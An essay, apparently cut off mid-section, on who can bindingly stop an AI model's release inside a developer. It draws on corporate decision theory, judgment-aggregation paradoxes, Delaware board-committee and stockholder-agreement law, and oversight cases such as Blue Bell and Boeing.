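# Who Makes the Binding Safety Decision Inside an AI Developer

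## What makes a group's decision the company's decision

An AI developer trains artificial intelligence models and supplies them to users. Before a new model is released, staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons or break into computer networks. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or attach conditions. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, the safeguards those capabilities trigger and who decides. Across these companies, frameworks, charters and contracts give safety roles to advisory groups, board committees, trusts, councils and outside assessors, but only some of these bodies can stop a release.

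Under the OpenAI rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a safety group's conclusion that a new model should not be released is not a company decision. The rules give "all final decisions" to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the leadership may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask of every developer who can stop a system, as distinct from recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns.

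### From charter to staff

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, but it can act only through people, so it needs rules for whose acts count as its own. The first of these rules are in the charter, the founding document that the company files with a state. The charter sets out the company's purpose and its classes of stock, and it may reserve certain decisions for particular stockholders. Stockholders normally elect the directors, who together form the board. The board holds the general power to run the company, and directors exercise that power as a body, so one director's email telling the engineers to halt a launch is generally not a decision of the company.

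Boards meet only occasionally, so they delegate power. A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has given some of its powers, within the limits of state corporation law. An officer is a senior executive, such as the chief executive, who acts for the company under powers the board gives and can withdraw. Officers delegate tasks to staff. If a chief executive sets up a safety group, it has only the power that the chief executive's instructions give it, and only while those instructions last.

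Directors and officers owe the corporation a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and with loyalty to the corporation and its purpose. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. The PBC form changes what directors have to consider but does not add anyone who can stop a release.

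Power over a release can also come from outside this chain. A business partner or a trust may hold an approval right, usually set by contract or charter, which means an action needs its consent to go ahead. A group's title doesn't reliably show how much power it has. A "safety board" may consist of employees whom an officer can reassign, and an investor may hold a veto through an obscure clause in an investment contract.

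### Authority, convening and binding dissent

A body's "no" settles the matter only if three conditions hold. The body needs *authority*, a power given by law, charter, contract or company policy to make a decision the rest of the organisation must follow. It needs working rules for *convening*, which cover who can call it together, what others must bring to it and how many members must take part. It also needs *binding dissent*, so that its refusal stops the action unless a stated higher body overturns it by a stated procedure. Three invented companies show how a body can meet two of these conditions and still lack the power to decide.

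At the first company, a committee must approve every new model and can meet whenever a member asks. Only a recorded vote of the full board can overturn its refusals. A month after one launch, customers discover that the model gives usable instructions for making a toxin. The committee meets that evening and votes to withdraw the model, but it has authority only over new releases, not models already on sale, so its vote is a recommendation.

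The directors on another company's safety committee can halt any release, and only the full board can reverse them. But they consider a model only when the chief executive refers it. If the chief executive classes a powerful new system as a minor update and does not refer it, the model can ship without anyone overruling the committee or breaking a rule. A quorum requirement can also prevent the committee from acting. If three of its four members must attend and two resign, the remaining two cannot use the committee's powers.

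A third company has a release council that decides on every model and can call its own meetings. The council votes against a release. The chief executive, who appoints the members, replaces two of them overnight and calls a second vote in the morning, which reverses the refusal. The council had authority and it met, but the chief executive could undo its decision by changing its members. An appeal to the full board, with reasons and a recorded vote, would have been compatible with binding dissent, which allows a higher body to overturn a refusal openly.

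The third case resembles a concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how developers govern the models they use in-house. The primer proposes that a staff team report to an independent oversight board, which would make the final decisions on internal use. It acknowledges that an external board is not an infallible solution, because much depends on the board's ultimate authority and on who else can disband or overrule it. As evidence, it cites what happened to the decisions of OpenAI's previous board.

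The documents can show whether the three conditions hold on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for more, because they consider a stop authority nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want companies either to disclose a stop that someone has exercised or tested under independent observation, or to state honestly that there has been none. That seems fair, since the first drill would reveal a quorum problem of the kind just described.

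### French: recognising a corporate decision

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure that turns the acts of some employees into acts of the company. It consists of a chart of positions and levels of power, and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision is the corporation's and not merely that of the individuals who made it. These rules are partly procedural and partly drawn from the company's basic policies. In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives must decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Each may have private motives, but if they follow the procedure and their decision to join fits established policy, French holds that Gulf Oil has joined for its own reasons.

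Under French's theory, the safety group's memo and the board's resolution can contain the same words but have completely different standing, because the organizational chart gives their writers different positions. The policy half of the test is harder to apply when an officer who has the power to release models releases one in breach of the company's own safety framework. The release follows the company's procedure but violates its policy. Under the theory, this seems to be less than a full corporate decision, even though the model has been released and the company will bear the consequences.

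French went further and concluded that corporations are moral agents and can deserve blame as people do. Many philosophers reject this. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if some groups are moral agents, it makes little sense to count the corporation itself among them, and he concludes that the state should not prosecute corporations for crimes. Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, calls corporate moral agency a fallacy and would move business ethics towards political philosophy and the rule of law. These objections don't undermine the recognition rules, since even a company with no mind needs a rule on whose signature releases a model. A more awkward objection here is that the chart may not describe how people in a company really decide. If the sales team has announced a launch date and customers have signed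 contracts, the council that formally decides the following week may have little real choice.

### The same votes, two different decisions

French also assumes that there is a decision to recognise, but a committee can follow its procedure exactly without reaching one.

Take a release committee with three members, A, B and C. Its rule is to hold a model back if the model crosses a danger threshold *and* the safeguards are insufficient, and otherwise to let it go. The members study the evidence and reach these views:

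| | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards insufficient? | Hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

Every member has applied the rule correctly. B thinks the model is dangerous but well guarded, and C thinks the guards are weak but the model is harmless. Yet the committee as a whole believes that the threshold is crossed and the safeguards are insufficient, and refuses to hold the model back even though its own rule requires that when both are true. Without anyone changing their mind, the committee holds the model back if the chair calls a vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion, but releases the model if the chair calls a vote only on the conclusion.

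Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a valid contract existed, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant owes nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a problem with the same structure as early as 1837.

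A better voting rule will not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule should accept any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them (universal domain). It should give every member's views equal weight (anonymity). The group's answer on each proposition should depend only on who supports it, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity). The group's resulting views should also be complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

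For a committee of three, the table above is enough to prove the theorem. Write P for "the threshold is crossed" and Q for "the safeguards are insufficient". Holding back then corresponds to "P and Q", and release to "not both P and Q". Now count supporters:

- P has two, A and B.
- Q has two, A and C.
- "Not both P and Q" has two, B and C.

A rule that treats members alike and propositions alike must give all three propositions the same answer, since two of the three members support each one. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, rejecting "not both" commits it to "P and Q", and so to P, which it has also rejected. List and Pettit prove the result for any group of two or more, and Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes it as the first of a long list of such theorems.

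So a committee has to give something up, and what it gives up can determine the fate of the model:

| Rule | Result for A, B and C | What the committee gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Hold back | Equal treatment of propositions |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Release | Any collective view on the reasons |
| One named member decides | Hold back if A, release if B or C | Equal treatment of members |
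| Require more than two-thirds on every question | No decision | An answer to every question |
| Any one member can hold the model back | Hold back | Even-handedness between holding and releasing |

The premises-first rule lets the committee give reasons that support its decision, but it has drawbacks. List and Pettit point out that people disagree about what counts as a premise: a member convinced that a model is fit for release may reason backwards that the safeguards must be good enough. The rule can also bind a group to a result that none of its members wants. In their example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, but each employee rejects one of the three points, so all three oppose the purchase, even though it follows from the premises the group accepted.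 The rule also rewards insincere voting. If B, who wants the model released, votes no on the threshold as well, that premise fails 1 to 2 and the model is released.

Handing the choice to one person avoids the paradox. List and Pettit observe that many corporate bodies do something like this by giving directors implicit authority to keep the company's positions consistent, subject to appeal and, in the last resort, a shareholder revolt. Later work makes a single decider look even harder to avoid. As *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* recounts, Franz Dietrich and Christian List replaced the requirement to treat members equally with a weaker one, that the group accept whatever all its members accept. They also required only that the group's answer on each proposition depend on members' views of that proposition alone. For a sufficiently rich set of connected questions, the only rules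 that met these conditions were those in which one fixed person's views always prevail. A chief executive who decides alone, and whose own views are consistent, gives the company a consistent position, though it may go against the majority on a premise, as B's view of the safeguards does. But the company loses any assurance that the others' knowledge will count.

Under the two-thirds rule, the committee would decide nothing. Guaranteeing consistent answers to three questions takes a majority of more than two-thirds, which in a committee of three means unanimity, and A, B and C don't all agree on any of the questions. List and Pettit think such a rule would leave most groups in "a state of suspended animation". In a company, however, when the committee can't decide, a default determines whether the model ships. The model doesn't ship if a release needs the committee's consent, but it does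 if a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. Whoever wrote the default therefore has more influence over the outcome than any of the three members.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the last rule in the table as it is used in rocket launches, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The rule suits decisions in which a mistaken release does far more harm than a mistaken delay, but a developer might not accept it for every model.

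List and Pettit later drew a philosophical conclusion from this work, as French had from his. They argued that a group that sticks to its premises against its members' wishes holds views that are not simply theirs, and is therefore an agent in its own right. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested this argument empirically and found no such gap between the attitudes of groups and their members. It treats the paradox as a problem of institutional design and the existence of group minds as a separate question. This objection counts against the claim about agency but doesn't affect the practical result that a committee needs a rule on what it votes on before it can have a single decision.

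### Who answers for the result

Someone may have to answer for a company's decision, and that person need not be the one who made it. Four roles are easy to confuse here.

*Advising* means giving a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject, and an advisory body only advises. *Deciding* means making the choice that the organisation follows. *Reviewing afterwards* means examining a decision already taken, as an auditor does. A reviewer may find serious fault and change the next decision, but the model is already in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that when nobody can undo a decision, control exists only if somebody can prevent it beforehand. *Being answerable for the result* means having to explain the decision and face consequences if the explanation is inadequate.

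Companies can combine these roles or leave one empty. A safety group may advise, an officer decide and a board committee review, without any document establishing who is responsible if the model does harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record, made before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. They require the decision's owner to be a named person, rather than a committee or a job title. In their terms, the record provides answerability, meaning an explanation, but accountability requires that the explanation be able to lead to correction, reform or sanction. They consider naming an owner pointless if the record cannot change anything.

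A name on a record may still look arbitrary when dozens of people shaped the decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual responses, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and chose. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees object that the argument for this problem is too quick, as is the argument for Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They think both shortfalls in responsibility arise mainly from the method philosophers have used to look for it.

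Thompson (2017) thinks the search for responsible individuals can go much further than most organisations take it, and he examines the standard excuses in *Designing Responsibility*. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone in the chain could say it, and then nobody would be responsible. An executive who releases a risky model because a rival is about to do so makes much the same excuse, which every company in the industry could also offer. Ignorance is no excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish fast. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker disliked the available choices.

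Thompson concedes that this method has a limit, because after a great disaster the faults of all the individuals together can still seem small beside the harm. He proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design, with a duty to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. In the invented companies above, such an overseer would answer for the committee that met only when the chief executive chose, even if every person involved in the launch had followed the rules. Thompson admits the irony that this adds to the number of people involved. He also sees a conflict in the job, because overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge of the organisation. Much of that knowledge comes from friends inside it, so gaining more may require giving up some independence.

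## How Delaware law lets a board committee bind a corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and Delaware applies the same rules on boards and committees to them as to its other business corporations. Most of those rules are in Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law, whose current text appears in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. The latest amendments did not change Section 141; they changed only Sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

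### Section 141, step by step

Under subsection (a), the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can move a power from the board to someone else, such as a trust. Whoever receives the power takes on the board's duties to the same extent. A trustee with a charter power to halt releases would probably owe the company duties close to a director's duties of care and loyalty when using that power.

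Under subsection (b), every director must be a natural person, so a company cannot hold a seat. Unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a nine-member board, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. The bylaws can usually lower the quorum to a third, so three directors could meet and two could decide. They can also require more votes for a decision, such as seven of the nine directors to overrule a safety committee. Under subsection (d), the charter may give one director more votes than another, and the extra votes normally count in committees too.

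Subsection (c) lets the board delegate its power to a committee of one or more directors. For companies formed since July 1996, an ordinary board vote is enough to create one. The committee can use "all the powers and authority of the board" in managing the company, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws provide, with two exceptions. It cannot approve or recommend any matter, other than the election or removal of directors, that the statute requires stockholders to approve, such as a merger. It also cannot change the bylaws. Releasing a model falls under neither exception, so a committee whose mandate includes the power to halt a release can do so with the same legal force as the full board.

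The default quorum for a committee is a majority of the directors *then serving* on it, so vacant seats don't make a quorum harder to reach. Under this default, the two members left after the resignations in the earlier hypothetical would have made a quorum. The bylaws may also let the members who are present unanimously appoint another director to stand in for an absent or disqualified member.

Section 141 does not specify who may call a committee meeting or require managers to bring a committee any particular decision, so the bylaws or the board's resolution have to set those rules.

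Subsection (e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It also protects them when they rely on outside experts chosen with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within the expert's competence. This gives a staff safety group some indirect weight. Directors who approve a launch because of the group's favourable report can cite that report if someone sues them. If they launch against the group's advice, they will need another basis for their decision, perhaps a different expert's opinion. The subsection covers only directors and committee members, so it does not protect a chief executive who decides alone as an officer.

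Subsection (f) allows a board or committee to act without a meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically, such as by email, unless the charter or bylaws restrict this. If a director refuses to consent, the others can still make the decision, but they have to hold a meeting and vote.

Charities are often nonstock corporations, which have no shares. The foundation that controls OpenAI's operating company is one. Subsection (j) applies the whole section to nonstock corporations, with "governing body" in place of the board and "members" in place of stockholders. But it also lets a nonstock corporation's charter set a quorum below a third and provide for an entirely different way of managing the organisation, so the charter is the first place to check who can bind a charity of this kind.

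### Employees and outsiders

A board committee consists of directors, so a council of engineers or a panel of professors does not qualify, even if the company calls it a board committee. Such a group can still have binding power, but that power must come from the charter, a contract, or a delegation that the board can withdraw.

In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, reviewed the limits of delegation. Directors may delegate duties to officers and employees, but they may not delegate a core task and bind themselves to accept that person's decision. In *Clarke*, one of the cases he discussed, a board let two officers sell all the company's assets on any terms they liked above a minimum price. The court held the delegation invalid because the officers' view of what was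 best for the company might differ from the board's. In *Field*, directors agreed to issue shares at a ratio that an appraiser would fix between a floor and a cap, and the court objected that they had committed the company before seeing the appraisal. In *Bally's*, the directors could end a casino management contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach their duties, which in effect left the decision to the lawyer.

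The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* also makes officers' and agents' authority to act for the company subject to Section 141(a).

A board resolution that made an outside panel's verdicts on new models final, even if the directors later disagreed, would be open to the same objection. It is less clear that the objection would succeed, because the cases concern mergers, share issues and control of a company's main business, whereas boards routinely leave product launches to managers. The safe course is for the board to keep the power to end the panel's mandate, but then the panel can reject models only as long as the directors tolerate it.

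Stockholders cannot easily bypass the board by adopting a bylaw. Laster cites a Delaware Supreme Court ruling, *AFSCME*, under which bylaws may regulate how directors reach a decision but may not dictate what they decide. A bylaw could require the board to hear from the safety council before every launch, but one that required the board to obey the council would probably fail.

### Special committees and the power to say no

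Delaware's judges have worked out, mainly in disputes over money, what gives a board committee real power to refuse. The typical case is a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder. A controller who sells the company a mine, for example, wants a high price and may have picked the directors who will agree to it. Courts can test such a deal for "entire fairness", which requires the defendants to show that both the price and the bargaining were fair. A company can improve its position by having a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal negotiate it. The courts then examine whether that committee could really have refused the deal.

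In *Kahn v. Tremont*, Tremont had bought a block of shares in NL Industries from Valhi. The investor Harold Simmons effectively controlled all three companies. Tremont had appointed a special committee of three outside directors, but two of them left most of the work to the chairman, who had earlier earned substantial fees from Simmons's companies. The committee's advisers also had links to those companies. The trial court had treated the committee as independent and made the plaintiff prove that the deal was unfair. In 1997, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision and put the burden of proving fairness back on the defendants.

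The committee in *Southern Peru* had better credentials, with independent members and well-known advisers. The controlling stockholder, Grupo México, wanted Southern Peru to buy its stake in a private mining company, Minera México, for about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares. The board asked the committee only to evaluate this proposal. The committee's bankers valued Minera on its own at far less than the asking price. The committee and its bankers then switched to valuation methods that closed the gap, rather than refusing the deal or looking for another. In 2011 the Court of Chancery blamed a "controlled mindset" and awarded about $2 billion, including interest, against the controller's side. The Supreme Court upheld the award the following year.

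In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43 per cent of M&F Worldwide and had offered $24 a share for the rest. It said at the outset that it would not proceed without the approval of an independent committee and of a majority of the other stockholders. The committee chose its own lawyers and bankers, could reject the deal for good, and negotiated the price up to $25. After the other stockholders approved the deal, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, under which judges leave a decision alone if the directors acted loyally and with care. The rule applied only if the controller accepted both conditions from the start. The committee also had to be independent, free to choose its advisers and reject the deal for good, and careful in negotiating the price. The stockholders had to vote with full information and without coercion.

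Much of this applies to a safety committee. Its members should not depend on the executive pressing for the launch, and they need their own experts and the complete test results. *Southern Peru* is the most instructive of the three cases because independent people with good advisers still failed to treat refusal as an option. A safety committee can make the same mistake if managers ask it only which safeguards would make next month's launch acceptable.

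This enforcement works less well for release decisions. Stockholders brought these cases because they had lost money to a controller on the other side of a deal. An ordinary release decision involves no such conflict of interest, so a judge would normally leave it to the directors unless the claim was that they had failed to oversee safety at all.

### The 2025 changes to Section 144

In March 2025 the Delaware legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which rewrote Section 144, the provision on conflicted transactions. Many people saw the act as an effort to win back companies that were considering a move to another state after recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

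The amended section provides a "safe harbor", a set of steps that protects those involved from court orders and damages claims over the conflict. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the Supreme Court had held that a controller needed both of the *M&F* safeguards to get business judgment review of any deal from which it gained a special benefit. Under the new text, approval by a committee *or* by a vote of the disinterested stockholders is enough for most deals with a controller, but a deal in which the controller takes the company private still needs both. In either case, the defendants can instead show that the deal was fair.

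A committee counts for this purpose only if the board has expressly given it authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and "to reject" it. The statute now requires this power to reject, which judges had developed case by case. The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each is disinterested. The members must know the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested members must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

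Other parts of the test are less demanding than in the cases. The section does not require the committee to choose its own advisers. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, the director is strongly presumed to be disinterested, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. Nomination by the controller is not enough on its own. A committee chairman with old business ties, like the one in *Tremont*, might now be harder to challenge. Even if the committee refuses a deal, the deal could still qualify for protection through a stockholder vote or proof of fairness.

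Stockholders soon challenged the act under Delaware's constitution, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the safe harbors do not unlawfully strip the Court of Chancery of its powers, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that arose before the act. Because the court was answering constitutional questions, it did not have to judge whether any particular committee had real power to reject a transaction.

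### How far a contract can tie the board's hands

A company can also create a veto by contract. The main recent dispute about this involved an investment bank that its founder, Ken Moelis, took public in 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement requiring the board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action. The agreement also let him select most of the directors and gave his nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. By the time a court ruled on the dispute, he had sold enough shares to lose his voting majority, but under the agreement he could keep control of the board with around 7 per cent of the publicly held class of shares.

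A pension fund sued in 2023, and in February 2024 Laster struck down most of the agreement. He first asked whether it was an internal governance arrangement or an ordinary commercial contract. A loan agreement may stop a company from paying dividends, but that restriction protects the loan, and a company that breaks it usually faces a claim for money. The Moelis agreement did not protect an underlying commercial deal. It allocated control indefinitely, and the board could not end it.

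Laster then asked whether the agreement removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. He found that the consent rights covered virtually everything a board does and had reduced the board to an advisory body. The clause on committee seats was also invalid, because Section 141(c) gives the board the power to choose committee members. He did not decide whether a shorter list of consent rights would have been lawful, so his ruling would not necessarily have invalidated a contract that covered only the release of dangerous models.

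The company argued that the rights had no effect because Moelis had never exercised them. Laster concluded the opposite: "The best deterrents are never used." Directors who expect a refusal do not make the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an unused stop authority is only a claim. Whether an unused power deters people may depend on whether they expect it to be used. Moelis was the founder, chairman and chief executive, and his directors had good reason to believe he would use his rights. Engineers may not expect the same of a safety committee that has approved every model it has reviewed.

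Laster pointed out that Moelis could have achieved most of what he wanted through the charter. Even after the company went public, the board could have issued him a single "golden share" of preferred stock, with consent rights that would have become part of the charter. Laster also suggested that the legislature could change the law on stockholder agreements. The legislature did so later that year by adding Section 122(18), according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

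The new provision lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder not to take specified actions, or not to take them without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". The board sets the minimum consideration for the promise. A promise is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter, or that Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter. The consent need not come from the stockholder who receives the promise, so a charity that owns shares could apparently obtain a promise that the company will not release any model without the approval of an independent panel of scientists.

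Supporters of the provision wanted certainty. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the amendments were meant largely to remove the "taint of facial invalidity" from such agreements, meaning the risk that a court would find them unlawful in all circumstances. Laster also accepted, in part, a commercial argument from an earlier Chancery ruling, *Sample*. Investors may pay more for shares that come with protection against later board decisions, and a board that can never make a lasting promise has less to bargain with.

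The argument against these contracts is that directors owe duties to the whole company but lose the power to act on them. This can worry other stockholders, as it did at Goosehead Insurance, where the founders and the other original owners had to consent to decisions about senior officers and could designate nominees for most of the board. In September 2022 the company appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer, and its share price fell by more than 21 per cent in a day. If these rights had been in the charter, they would at least have been on file with the state, and changing them would have required a stockholder vote.

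For a safety veto, I would give the commercial argument less weight than the argument about commitment.

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares and cannot vote for directors, so a promise that the next board cannot easily drop may be worth some loss of flexibility. The problem with directors' duties remains, because directors could be held responsible for a decision that the contract prevented them from making.

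On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling without deciding whether the agreement had violated Section 141(a). It held that the disputed terms were at most voidable, meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them successfully. A void term never has legal effect and can't be repaired. Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed Stockholders Agreement Adopted in Violation of DGCL Was Voidable* explains that the court relied on the company's ability to reach the same result lawfully, for example by amending its charter. The pension fund had also waited too long to sue over the 2014 agreement. In May the court reversed a similar Chancery ruling in *Wagner v. BRP Group*. *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026) reports that the plaintiff in that case conceded that *Moelis* barred her general attack on the agreement.

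Section 122(18) now covers most new agreements of this kind, so the unanswered question matters mainly for governance contracts with non-stockholders. A company that gave a veto to an outside safety institute that owns none of its shares could still face the argument that Laster accepted in 2024.

The Goosehead dispute produced a compromise that a safety contract could copy. In June 2026, Laster (2026) approved a settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* that narrowed the owners' consent rights and added a "fiduciary out", which lets the board act without the owners' consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this. The board must normally notify the owners first and hear them at a board meeting, and they can challenge its reasoning in court. A similar clause in a safety contract would create binding dissent, with the board as the higher body.

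### One sentence in four documents

A company's written statement that "the safety committee may halt a release" gives more or less protection depending on which document it appears in.

| Document | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board | A new resolution, by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum or by unanimous written consent |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders together | A board resolution, a stockholder vote and a filing with the state |
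| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder together | An amendment or waiver, unless the contract gives the company a way out |
| Company policy | Whoever issued it, often the chief executive | A new version or an exception |

If the committee's authority comes from a *board resolution*, the board can reverse a halt, narrow the committee's mandate or replace its members. Three votes may be enough on a nine-member board if only five directors attend. Committee members who are directors can vote against any of these actions and can force a meeting by refusing to sign a written consent, but they cannot stop a majority. A higher voting requirement in the charter or bylaws would make the committee more secure.

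A *charter provision* is harder to remove, because under Section 242 an amendment normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of the outstanding voting shares. If one founder holds most of the votes and has a friendly board, that founder may in practice control both approvals. If the power belongs to a special class of stock, that class normally gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its rights. Stockholders may also be able to get around the provision without amending it, because a majority of the shares can usually remove directors without cause, and the new board can then appoint a more obliging safety committee. The charter can prevent this by letting a particular class of stock elect the committee's members, since only that class could then remove them without cause.

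The company might sign a *contract* with a charity that owns some of its shares, promising not to release any model over the committee's objection. OpenAI's charity and its operating company have a contract with each other. The committee would not be a party to the promise, so the charity could waive it, perhaps in exchange for something else, and the committee might have no right to object. If the company were going to break the promise, the charity would need a court order before the release, because money would be a poor remedy and the company may be unable to recall a model that others have already copied.

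A *company policy* gives the committee the least protection. A chief executive who issued the policy can rewrite it just before a launch, or approve an exception for one model, without a vote of the directors or the stockholders. If the board adopted the policy and kept the power to amend it, the chief executive needs the board's approval to do either.

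## Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's: who answers when safety is not overseen

Delaware judges rarely second-guess a board's decision to release a product. But directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems inside the company and respond to them. A director can breach this duty without casting a vote, so it matters most at companies where safety questions never reach the board.

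### From Caremark to Stone

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. Directors who heard no bad news therefore faced little risk of liability.

Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery narrowed this rule in 1996, in a case about the health-care company Caremark. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems reasonably designed to give managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and recognised two ways to breach the duty. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) calls the first an *information-systems claim*,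 in which the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls. It calls the second a *red-flags claim*, in which the directors consciously failed to act on warnings of wrongdoing that reached them.

Both claims require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that sets up a poor reporting system but sincerely thinks it adequate has not breached the duty. The requirement also affects who pays, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith. Allen described oversight as possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which to win a judgment. He defended the high bar, arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to serve as directors while still giving them a reason to take the work seriously.

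Plaintiffs also face a procedural obstacle. The claim is for the company's losses, so it belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) if they first ask the board to act and it wrongly refuses. They can skip that request only by showing, with specific facts, that the board could not consider it impartially, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

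### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 its products infected eight people with listeria, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and turned to an investment fund, which provided a $125 million credit facility and bought a $100 million warrant to acquire 42 per cent of the company. The fund also received the right to appoint a director with a third of the board's votes. A stockholder sued over the losses.

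Inspectors found condensation dripping into Blue Bell's ice-cream cartons in 2009 and 2010. The company recorded five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The managers knew about the problem but, according to the plaintiff, did not tell the board. The only mention of food safety in the 2014 board minutes was a vice-president's remark that an outside audit had gone well. On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials notified the company of further positive tests. The board met six days later without discussing listeria, and first heard of the problem after a limited recall had begun. In late March, as the recalls grew, it passed a resolution supporting management.

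Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular place for it on the board's agenda and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular reports to the board on operations, so the judge thought the plaintiff was really complaining that an existing system had worked badly.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Managers had manuals and audits, but the directors had made no effort to ensure that food-safety information reached the board. The court inferred that the directors had consciously failed to try, which amounts to bad faith. Gibson Dunn (2019) explains that nominal compliance with federal food rules did not change this conclusion because it did not show that the board was monitoring safety. The case later settled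 for $60 million.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings. The fleet was grounded for twenty months, and in 2020 Boeing estimated its costs, apart from litigation, at $20 billion.

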